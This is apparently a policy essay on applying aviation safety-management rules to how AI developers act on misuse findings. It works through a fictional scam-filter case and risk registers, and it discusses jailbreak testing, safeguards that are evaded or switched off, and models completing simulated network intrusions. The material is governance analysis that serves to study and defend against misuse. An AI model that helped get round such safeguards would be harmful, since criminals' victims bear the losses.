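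Misuse findings are relevant to the first of these numbers and to the number of groups. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company does not claim that the scientists in its case studies intended harm, so they can't be counted as 35 attempts to build a weapon. But if the findings persuaded the company that groups were twice as likely to try, its estimate would double. If the findings did not persuade it, the company could record that conclusion and the reason.

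### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring this step. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their models after release to learn whether the risks are still acceptable. They must also update their model report to the EU's AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting a risk has been materially undermined. A misuse finding that contradicted an assumption behind the justification could meet that test.

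Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code, which is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, not the public, so a company could be revising its assessments under the Code without outsiders knowing. Anthropic also keeps legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents, so it may follow a practice even if the policy doesn't mention it.

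### Proposals from aviation and nuclear power

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for AI developers that borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then pairs indicators of risk with indicators of control. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a test of hacking skills must have a specified level of security, to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must stop development until it can.

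Their risk register would record each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, both kinds of indicator, and an action plan with deadlines. Anthropic's reports contain some of this information, but "low" does not specify a tolerance, that is, how much misuse would be too much.

Campos and colleagues want developers to keep watching the indicators after release, partly as a safeguard against risk estimates that were too optimistic. They suggest tracking real incidents through records of how customers use the model, but say only that serious incidents "could induce new mitigations". One of their suggested control indicators, the number of jailbroken interactions each month, has the same fault as a count of banned accounts, since it rises when the developer looks harder. The framework is strongest on what to decide before release, and is less definite than Part 5 about what a company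 must do when a control fails in use.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues mainly that AI developers should document how they deal with safety problems and why they accept particular risks. It cites research on Japanese nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that organisations met formal requirements while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. It also notes that a nuclear operator can be liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

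Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce a responsible company's liability, despite the fear that written findings will help a plaintiff. American courts can find a company negligent for falling short of reasonable practice even if its whole industry does the same, as a court did in 1932 with the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio. A developer that promptly reassessed a failed safeguard could use its records to show reasonable care. The argument is weaker for a developer that recorded the failure and then did nothing for four months. Much of the evidence for the argument also comes from nuclear operators, which are regulated far more heavily than AI companies.

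### Which steps of the loop are visible?

The table compares Anthropic's public record on misuse with the steps an airline would follow.

| Step | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Collect findings | Investigations, paid hackers, searches of criminal forums | Present |
| Look for patterns | Analysis of 832 banned accounts; 30-day search of state-linked activity | Present |
| Decide whether a control failed | Descriptions of individual cases, mostly without failure rates | Partial |
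| Reassess the risk | A corrected rating after the filter gap, but no clear case after customer misuse | Partial |
| Strengthen the control | New classifiers for weapons and explosives | Present |
| Test the new control before use | Paid attacks on significant changes to the biological filters | Partial |
| Check that it works in service | The failure of the chikungunya ban, but no results for the new weapons classifiers | Partial |
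| Make someone accountable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report | Partial |
| Link each finding to a decision and a review date | Nothing comparable to an entry in a hazard log | Not visible |

Anthropic is strongest at the steps its investigators and engineers can complete themselves, and weaker at those that require one team to change another team's conclusions. Boeing had a similar weakness, since managers heard employees' concerns but did not consistently enter them into the safety management system. Whether Anthropic has the same problem depends on what its investigators send to the people who write the risk report, and on what those people are required to do with it.

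## How would the loop handle a misuse finding?

Suppose an AI developer had to send every misuse finding to the people who assess its risks, much as an airline must do with a failed control. A small fictional fraud case, with illustrative numbers, shows what those people would do with a finding.

The developer sells a model that businesses use to write messages to their customers. Its risk register includes the risk that criminals will use the model to write scam messages, on the assumption that a filter catches 90% of such requests. In May a Polish phone company reports a wave of fake delivery notices, each tailored to its recipient. Investigators trace them to 40 accounts that share payment details and were used only in Polish.

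AI developers have no standard procedure for what comes after a misuse finding. Linking what a developer observes after release to its earlier risk analysis is still an open problem, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes. Published proposals cover several of the steps, and the aviation rules can supply the others.

### From a complaint to a failed control

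The investigators ban the accounts the same day, because the ban doesn't depend on a risk assessment. They also record the finding and link it to the register entry on scam messages. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, recommends that developers monitor for misuse and plan how to use the cases they find in later decisions. Linking the finding to a particular entry goes beyond this guidance and means somebody has to compare the case with what the company had assumed.

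Staff first check the logs and find that the filter was on for all 40 accounts. To measure its catch rate, Polish speakers then write 500 new requests modelled on this fraud and others. Staff can't use the ring's own requests for this, because scammers reword whatever the filter blocks and try again. The filter catches 300 of the 500 requests and misses 40%, four times the 10% that the company had assumed. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the difference. If scammers make 10,000 requests a month in Polish, 4,000 get through instead of the expected 1,000.

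The company now chooses among the FAA's four outcomes and concludes that the control is ineffective, so it has to reassess the risk. The other three outcomes don't fit because performance is not acceptable, staff followed procedures when using the filter, and the register already covers scam messages.

### A new filter

The reassessment begins with how the filter fits into the product. The 90% figure came from a test of 1,000 requests, nearly all in English, and the company launched a Polish version in January without repeating the test. The figure is therefore unreliable for Polish and every other language besides English, so the company schedules tests in each of them. It would have missed this wider problem if its engineers had only added the ring's favourite phrases to the filter.

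Retraining the filter will take several weeks. Until then, two Polish-speaking reviewers check new accounts that write many similar messages. Part 5 would not require this interim control, but several of the accidents described earlier happened while a company was waiting for a permanent fix.

The first retrained version catches 470 of the original 500 requests, but it also blocks 60 of 1,000 genuine delivery notices, which would make the product useless to courier companies. Engineers adjust it until it blocks only 8 of the genuine notices. They then test it on 500 scam requests not used in training, because a filter can score well on examples it was trained on without doing any better against real scammers. It catches 440 of the new requests, or 88%. NIST also suggests that developers consider retesting with the added safeguards in place before they deploy.

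*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published proposal to a complete loop. Its hypothetical developer pays testers to keep looking for ways past its safeguards after release, and uses the results to update a numerical estimate of the risk. Before the estimate passes a set threshold, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access to the model. Clymer and colleagues allow one month for this, which they call an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer needs. The aviation rules would benefit from a deadline too. However, the proposed method mainly concerns inexperienced people attempting large-scale harm, and it is triggered by a test result, whereas the fraud case starts with an outside complaint about a weakness that the company's own tests had missed.

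### Accepting the shortfall or adding a control

The new filter still falls short of the 90% standard in the register. Under the company's policy, the head of messaging owns this risk and may accept it as long as the filter meets that standard. Below 90%, the vice-president for product decides. The chief risk officer, who isn't responsible for selling any product, checks the figures and can object. Campos and colleagues recommend this separation between the managers who make risk decisions and the people who advise on them.

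The vice-president can either accept that 12% of scam requests (1,200 a month) get through or keep the two reviewers permanently. The 1,200 is 200 more than the company previously thought it was accepting. During the weeks of retraining, the reviewers caught about half of the messages that the filter missed, so keeping them might reduce the number to 600.

If one scam message in 500 succeeds and costs its victim $2,000, stopping 600 messages saves victims about $2,400 a month. The reviewers cost $10,000 a month and delay honest customers. The vice-president accepts the shortfall until the end of September and writes down the reasons.

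This decision depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the company can only guess. With 100,000 requests a month, the reviewers would save victims $24,000 and be worth keeping, even at twice the cost. The kind of harm matters even more. A filter that let through 12% of requests for help with a biological weapon would need another control behind it, whatever the reviewers cost. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it pays the reviewers while the victims bear the losses. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the manager whose budget it affects.

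The 88% is uncertain. A filter with a true rate of 90% would score this low about one time in twelve, so the shortfall may not be real, but the true rate could also be as low as 85%. The company records 85% as its new assumption. NIST suggests a similar "margin of safety" between estimated and actual risk, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks.

### The register entry before and after

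| Field | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use the model to write scam messages | The same |
| Assumption | The filter catches 90% of requests | The filter catches at least 85% in Polish and 90% in English; other languages unknown |
| Evidence | One test of 1,000 requests, nearly all in English | Old filter caught 300 of 500 in Polish; new filter caught 440 of 500 |
| Control | Filter | Filter retrained on Polish scams |
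| Indicator | Accounts banned for fraud each month | Number caught in a monthly test of 500 Polish requests |
| Alert level | None | Fewer than 425 |
| Owner | Head of messaging | Head of messaging |
| Accepted by | Head of messaging | Vice-president for product, until 30 September |
| Notified | Nobody | Phone company; businesses that resell the model; other developers |
| Review date | Next April | 30 September, or before any new model |

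A filter that still caught 88% would fall below the alert level of 425 by chance about once in five years of monthly tests, while one that had slipped to 80% would almost certainly fall below it in the first month. In July, August and September the filter catches 437, 431 and 442, so the vice-president renews the acceptance. Staff add newly discovered scams to the test each month, since otherwise the filter could keep its score while criminals switched to scams the test didn't include. If a result fell below 425, the company would reopen the entry and start again.

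Several proposals recommend such a register. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests including risks that are difficult to assess. Campos and colleagues' version has no separate fields for the assumption, the evidence or a review date. The assumption field is the most important because it lets an investigator with no training in risk assessment see that a finding contradicts the entry.

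*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, says AI developers are in some ways well placed to keep hazard logs because they already publish test results and descriptions of risks. This seems too optimistic, because nobody is responsible for a published test result or has to return to it when a customer proves it wrong.

### If the filter had been off

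Suppose instead that all 40 accounts used the company's email app, where an engineer had turned the filter off for a trial in March and forgotten to turn it back on. When staff run the 500 Polish requests with the filter on, it catches 452. The assumption about the filter was right, but the company was not applying it in the email app.

This calls for corrective action. The company turns the filter on, checks its other products and finds out why nobody noticed. It also searches the app's messages since March, because other criminals could also have used it without the filter. Retraining would waste time because the filter works. FAA inspectors make the same distinction when a faulty part leaves a factory despite the manufacturer's checks.

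Correction may not be enough, however. If any engineer can turn off the filter for two months without anyone noticing, that is a separate hazard and needs its own entry. A suitable control would be to send an automatic test request through every product each day and raise an alarm if the filter does not block it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, has companies allow a margin for people getting around or deactivating safeguards. The chapter covers only "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, which probably excludes a fraud ring of this size.

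### If the register had no entry

In another version of the case, the ring uses the model's voice feature to call people and pose as bank staff. The register covers only written scams, and the filter doesn't process calls. No control has failed, because nobody had assessed the risk of voice scams and chosen a control for it.

The company therefore needs a new entry. At first, the assumption field is marked "unknown", and the entry has an owner, a temporary limit on calls from new accounts and a review date two weeks away. Although both involve fraud, filing the case under the existing entry would make the 90% figure appear to cover telephone calls, which nobody had tested. As a simple test, a case needs a new entry if the control in the existing entry couldn't have caught it.

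Existing safety frameworks seem weak at dealing with new risks discovered after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10% for its mechanism for doing this. The company had promised to update its list of risk areas at least once a year, but not to analyse a new risk when monitoring revealed one. The evaluation recommends that such a discovery trigger further analysis, which may mean updating several or all risk assessments.

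### New models and other companies

The fraud case began with the launch in Polish, a change that nobody assessed. Under Part 5, an airline must apply risk management to new and revised systems. Similarly, before releasing a new model, or an existing one in a new market, an AI developer could reopen every entry with an assumption that the release could make false. To make this practical, each entry has to state which versions of the model and filter the company tested.

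A new model that writes more persuasive Polish would affect the entry on scam messages even if the filter still caught 88%, because more than one message in 500 might then succeed. An entry about stolen passwords might not be affected. The European Commission has a similar rule for systemic risks. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish the assessment before putting the model on the market.

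The duty to notify others also applies to AI developers. The phone company can block the ring's numbers, and businesses that resell the model can look for the same pattern among their own customers. An airline does not typically have to warn its competitors, but an AI developer has reason to, because a banned fraud ring is likely to move to another developer's model. NIST recommends sharing verified reports of misuse with other developers. The notice should describe the pattern without including customers' messages or the wording that got past the filter. It should also ask for a reply, which Part 5 does not require, so that the developer learns whether anyone acted.

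The table shows which steps have a counterpart in AI proposals and which are constructions from the aviation rules.

| Step | Part 5 | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Link each finding to a register entry | § 5.71 | Construction; NIST asks only for a plan to use findings |
| Test the control again | § 5.73(a) | Clymer and colleagues |
| Choose among four outcomes | §§ 5.73(b), 5.75 | Construction |
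| Reassess when an assumption fails | § 5.51(d) | European Commission, for systemic risks |
| Evaluate the new control before release | § 5.55(d) | NIST |
| Move the decision up a level if the control falls short | § 5.23(b) | Construction; Part 5 requires levels but not this rule |
| Reopen entries for a new model | § 5.51(a)–(b) | European Commission, for systemic risks |
| Notify others who could act | § 5.57 | NIST |

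### What the loop adds and what it costs

An ordinary incident response could have ended on the first day, with 40 accounts banned. The next ring to write in Polish would still have got 40% of its requests through, and the register would still have listed that rate as 10%. A good security team might also have retrained the filter, but it would not necessarily have tested other languages, corrected the register or asked a senior manager to accept the remaining risk.

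This extra work takes staff time. The estimate below leaves out the retraining and the temporary reviewers because the company might have paid for them even without the loop.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Linking the finding to the register and checking that the filter was on | 6 |
| First test of 500 requests, at three minutes each | 25 |
| Reassessment by five people for four hours each | 20 |
| Second test of 500 requests | 25 |
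| Collecting 1,000 genuine messages, at one minute each | 17 |
| Decision, register entry and notifications | 7 |
| Three monthly tests | 75 |
| Total | 175 |

That is about a month's work for one person. If the company had 200 findings a year and treated each separately, it would need 20 full-time staff. But many findings will stem from the same weakness. If grouping them reduced the 200 findings to 25 weaknesses, two or three people could handle the work.

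Evaluating the new filter also delays its release. If the evaluation took a week, the old filter would let through about 650 more scam messages in that time than the new one, assuming there were no temporary reviewers. For an urgent weakness, the developer could release the new filter at once to a small share of customers, measure how it performs and withdraw it within minutes if it blocks too much. The developer should still finish the full evaluation before recording the filter as an effective control.

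### What a small developer could drop

Part 5, as published by eCFR, requires an SMS to suit the size and complexity of the organisation. Its exemptions for businesses with a single pilot help show which parts are essential. Such a pilot does not need confidential reporting, levels of management for accepting risk, or a programme for explaining safety decisions to employees. But the pilot must still look for ineffective controls, reassess the risk when one fails, evaluate a new control before using it, and notify others who could help.

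A developer with five employees could make similar cuts. Reports can hardly be confidential when everyone would recognise the reporter, and only one person may have the authority to accept a risk. The register could be a spreadsheet with a dozen rows. NIST accepts that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, and the European Commission lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports.

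Tests can be smaller too. If the developer had tried only 100 Polish requests and the filter had caught 60, the true rate would almost certainly have been below 70%, low enough to show that the 90% assumption was wrong. That test would take five hours instead of 25. It would be less useful after the fix, because catching 88 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%. A small developer would have to accept that uncertainty or combine several months of tests.

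The developer should still record the assumption, assign an owner, set a review date and run the second test. These steps take little time, and without them the developer could close the accounts, change the filter and never learn whether the change worked.

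## Where does the comparison with aviation fail?

The fraud case suited the assurance loop unusually well because a phone company complained, investigators could trace the accounts, and staff could measure the filter the scammers had beaten. Many misuse findings will lack at least one of these advantages.

People who write about AI governance disagree about how much that matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from nuclear and aviation regulation, and describes the researchers as "quite optimistic" that such regulation can transfer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses NASA's reporting system as an example of how to encourage reports. *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*, from the security industry newsletter Venture in Security, takes the opposite view.

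### Attackers who adapt

The newsletter's main argument is that safety engineers face a stable problem, while security engineers face attackers who look for a way around each new control. A seatbelt works the same way in every crash because "gravity doesn't learn". The airline's new approach procedure kept working because the wind and the runway don't react to it. But a filter that catches 88% of scam messages in June could catch half of them in July as scammers adapt, even if the developer changes nothing.

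However, the article opens with a complaint from Dug Song, who founded the security company Duo, that an aircraft crashes in the same way only once or twice, while companies suffer the same breach again and again. If Song is right, much of the damage comes from known weaknesses that nobody fixed. Attackers don't need to adapt while the old method still works, and a company that followed up every failed control would stop many of them.

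New methods of attack require frequent testing by people who think like attackers. Aviation security has long used covert tests, in which staff pose as passengers and try to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. In tests that became public in 2015, they got past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A count of confiscated weapons would not have revealed this weakness. Two years later the screeners reportedly still failed about 80% of the time, so testing achieves little unless somebody acts on the results.

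OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier ones. This catches old weaknesses that return, but a developer also needs testers who invent new attacks.

The interval between tests makes a large difference. Suppose attackers find a way around a filter on average 60 days after each repair, and engineers need ten days to repair it once they know. The filter works only about half the time if good testers check it every 90 days, compared with about 80% of the time if they check it every week.

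The steps of the loop therefore still apply, but a successful check stays valid for less time. The airline could end its special monitoring after three good months. A developer should give each test result an expiry date and treat the control as unproven after that date until someone attacks it again.

### Harm outside the developer's view

An airliner crash becomes known without an occurrence report, but harm from an AI system may not. Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina on CircleID, added that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, while a body overseeing AI would depend on what companies volunteer. Developers often don't know what harm results either. They may see a customer ask for ransomware, but the attack happens on someone else's computers, perhaps months later.

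Public records of AI incidents give other developers little of the technical detail they would need. The AI Incident Database, which its founder modelled on aviation's databases, collects mostly news stories. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed its 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and accepted that it had fallen short of its original purpose, because journalists rarely have this detail. The database invites the companies involved to respond, but only 5.8% of new incidents have a response. In many deepfake cases, nobody knows who made the tool or who used it.

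The law helps only a little. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but does not require the same of companies that deploy those models. A deployer must report only if its own system counts as "high-risk", even though it may be the first to hear from a victim. Developers also lack robust procedures for monitoring incidents and standard templates for reporting them, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

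A defender of the comparison can reply that airlines learn mostly from events that outsiders never notice. Passengers on an unstable approach may think the landing was normal, and the airline finds out otherwise only because it records the flight. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep an even fuller record, with every request and answer.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers banking a closer match than aviation for this kind of monitoring. Banks check who their customers are, watch huge numbers of small transactions and report suspicious ones, even though the crime behind the money happened elsewhere. A cloud company that hosts a developer's model can act as a second observer. Google's platform, for example, logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's own practice. Unlike recording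 an aircraft's speed, such monitoring intrudes on privacy.

For a hosted model, the loop can show whether a safeguard worked, but seldom how much harm followed when it failed. Most of the loop is missing for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Ansari notes that a model on a customer's own machine has no shared monitoring, and that users can retrain it to remove its refusals. An aircraft maker would be in a similar position if it sold to anonymous buyers who removed the flight recorders and never read its safety bulletins.

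The developer of an open-weight model can still hear about misuse from the police or a security company, and can test its own published model. But it cannot ban users or fix the copies they have downloaded, so it can apply what it learns only to its next release. It has to make its main safety decision before publication, and assume that determined users will remove every safeguard inside the model.

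### Can small events warn of a catastrophe?

Airlines study minor events partly because they expect them to share causes with major ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a pyramid, and many have concluded that a company can prevent deaths by reducing the small accidents at the bottom.

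Critics object that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. They also object to the conclusion. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions.

Even in aviation, non-fatal incidents do not always predict deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang reported in 2000 that major American airlines with more non-fatal incidents did not have higher passenger death rates and, if anything, had lower ones.

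The pyramid is easier to defend when it covers only one type of accident. Unstable approaches and runway overruns share causes, so fewer unstable approaches should mean fewer overruns. It is a mistake to combine all kinds of events in one pyramid and expect the total to predict the worst ones.

A developer would make the same mistake by treating a fall in common misuse of AI as evidence that catastrophic misuse has become less likely. It could halve the number of scam messages without hindering a small group of virologists who want to make a weapon. Scammers and virologists have different skills and aims, and the developer may use different safeguards against them. The virologists might send a few careful requests that look like ordinary research and succeed at their first serious attempt. The developer would then have no earlier, harmless attempts to count.

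People seeking biological weapons may use the same tricks as scammers. The Iranian spyware group and the rocket builders in Yemen both hid their purpose by dividing the work. A developer that sees this tactic succeed in one area can test its biological safeguards against it the same day. Even when the harm was trivial, the developer can learn which safeguard failed and what else depends on it.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. This would be a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, so a successful attack by the developer's own testers could qualify.

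Ortega defends aviation as a template partly because its worst cases are as deadly as those feared from AI. He cites the 1977 Tenerife collision of two airliners, which killed 583 people, and the 11 September 2001 attacks, which killed about 3,000. Similar death tolls don't show that aviation's methods will work for AI, but the 2001 attacks do support his definition of an incident. Airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers because they assumed hijackers wanted to land and negotiate. The hijackers who seized an Air France aircraft in December 1994 apparently planned to crash it in Paris, which contradicted that assumption even though it was a single event rather than a trend.

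Developers can therefore use the loop to find weak safeguards from small events, but they cannot rely on such events to occur before a catastrophe. Ansari observes that aviation accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. No developer could reasonably accept a pandemic as a failure to learn from. For misuse on that scale, testing before release has to provide most of the protection, and the loop can only help to maintain it.

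### Models that change within months

The first known MD-11 bearing failure was in 2002, and airlines were still flying the plane in 2025. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model can differ from the last far more than one version of an aircraft differs from another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured one such change. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The network follows many best practices in cyber defence, and its designers did not plant a way in. The results below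 are for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had some advantages over a real attacker, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). Even so, a developer's risk register might include the assumption that its model cannot break into a well-defended company without human help. On this test, that assumption held for GPT-5.6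 Sol and failed for the next model.

An older indicator could have hidden how much GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, includes a simulated network attack on which Sol averaged 94% and Astra scored 100%. A developer that watched only this figure would have seen a small improvement, because Sol's score left almost no room for a large one. Irregular found a sharp increase on its harder tests.

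The safeguards changed with the model too. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the share of requests that were not refused fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The risk did not necessarily fall by as much, because an attacker who gets through now has a model that is far better at hacking. A developer therefore has to reassess both the safeguard and the damage that follows when it fails.

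This pace is one reason *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses civil aviation as a guide, calls the comparison imperfect. A model keeps changing while auditors examine it before release, and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

The best reply is that developers can also collect evidence much faster than airlines, as the fictional fraud team did when it tested its filter. Slow change also has drawbacks. The MD-11 warnings came so far apart that nobody connected them. A developer can keep up if it repeats its tests for every new model and replaces any that nearly every model passes, but it will never have the reassurance of twenty years of safe flights with the same aircraft.

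### Who can stop a dangerous model?

In aviation, nuclear power, food and medicine, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies show that they meet the standard, and inspectors check. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the risk of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor each year. For a large airliner, the FAA's guidance allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, contrast this approach with AI, where companies mainly govern themselves.

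AI developers write their own risk thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The company wrote that definition and judges whether a model meets it. AISI's tests support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, but AISI did not set the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons while discarding the risk thresholds that the nuclear age established.

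The contrast with AI developers is weaker for airlines than for aircraft makers. The one-in-a-billion figure applies to aircraft design, while under Annex 19 each airline decides which operational risks it will tolerate. Since airlines run the loop without an agreed figure for acceptable risk, AI developers can run it without one too.

A bigger problem is that AI lacks independent investigators. The NTSB is an independent agency (NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*), so it could blame the FAA for failures at Reagan National. Ansari warns that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

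Most incidents in the AI database lack the kind of detailed reports that transport investigators publish. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a researcher relied on such reports to identify 24 sources of risk in the case of the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that governments require companies to keep and share the data an investigator would need, such as activity logs, and train people to analyse it.

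| Power | Aviation in the US | AI in the US | AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerable risk | FAA for aircraft design; airlines for operations | Mostly developers | Mostly developers, under the Code of Practice |
| Investigate a serious failure | NTSB | No dedicated agency | No dedicated agency, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
| Take the product out of use | FAA can ground a fleet | No general power | Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses |

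The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 and the MD-11 after the Louisville crash, and lifted the MD-11 order after a Boeing review (Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates*). The closest AI equivalent is the European Commission's power to take a model off the market, which it has been able to use since August 2026. But nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives no power to take a model off the market. Ortega would go further and let a US agency require every relevant developer to fix a weakness found at one of them.

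A developer can run every step of the loop without these institutions, but if the developer wrongly decides that a risk is tolerable, nobody outside the company can overrule it. Southwest and Boeing made such mistakes even under a regulator's oversight. The best a developer can do alone is to write down in advance which findings would lead it to withdraw a model or feature, and to have someone whose pay does not depend on sales decide whether to withdraw it.

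### Who pays for a failure?

When an airliner crashes, the airline loses the aircraft, members of its crew and often many customers. Under the Montréal Convention of 1999, it must also compensate the family of a passenger killed in an accident on an international flight for proven losses up to roughly $200,000, even if it was not at fault. It must pay for losses above that amount unless it can show that it was not negligent.

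Most victims of AI misuse have no contract with the developer and may never have heard of it. As in the fraud case, they bear the losses while the developer pays for the safeguards.

Bad publicity does not reliably correct this. Richards and colleagues found few or no formal responses to many incidents involving systems that a large technology company had both built and run. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI got more substantial responses than individual users did.

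Aviation companies do not always protect themselves well either. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the risk of such a loss did not lead it to fix MCAS in time. Aviation accidents also kill outsiders, such as the 12 people who died on the ground at Louisville. Self-interest helps airlines take the loop seriously, but governments still had to require it.

Governments can create a similar incentive when the victims are not a company's customers. A drug gang's victims are not usually customers of the bank that handles its money, so banks once had little financial reason to look closely. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving most of its transactions without automatic monitoring. Prosecutors did not have to find each victim or prove their losses.

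That approach would suit AI misuse better than relying only on lawsuits by victims. Even if the law held developers liable for misuse, as Kierans and colleagues propose, a victim would have to find out which model the criminal used before suing its developer, and often could not. A regulator could instead use a developer's own test records to penalise it for leaving a failed safeguard in place. Without such a penalty, a developer will still learn from the loop that a safeguard has failed, but may have little financial reason to pay for a better one.
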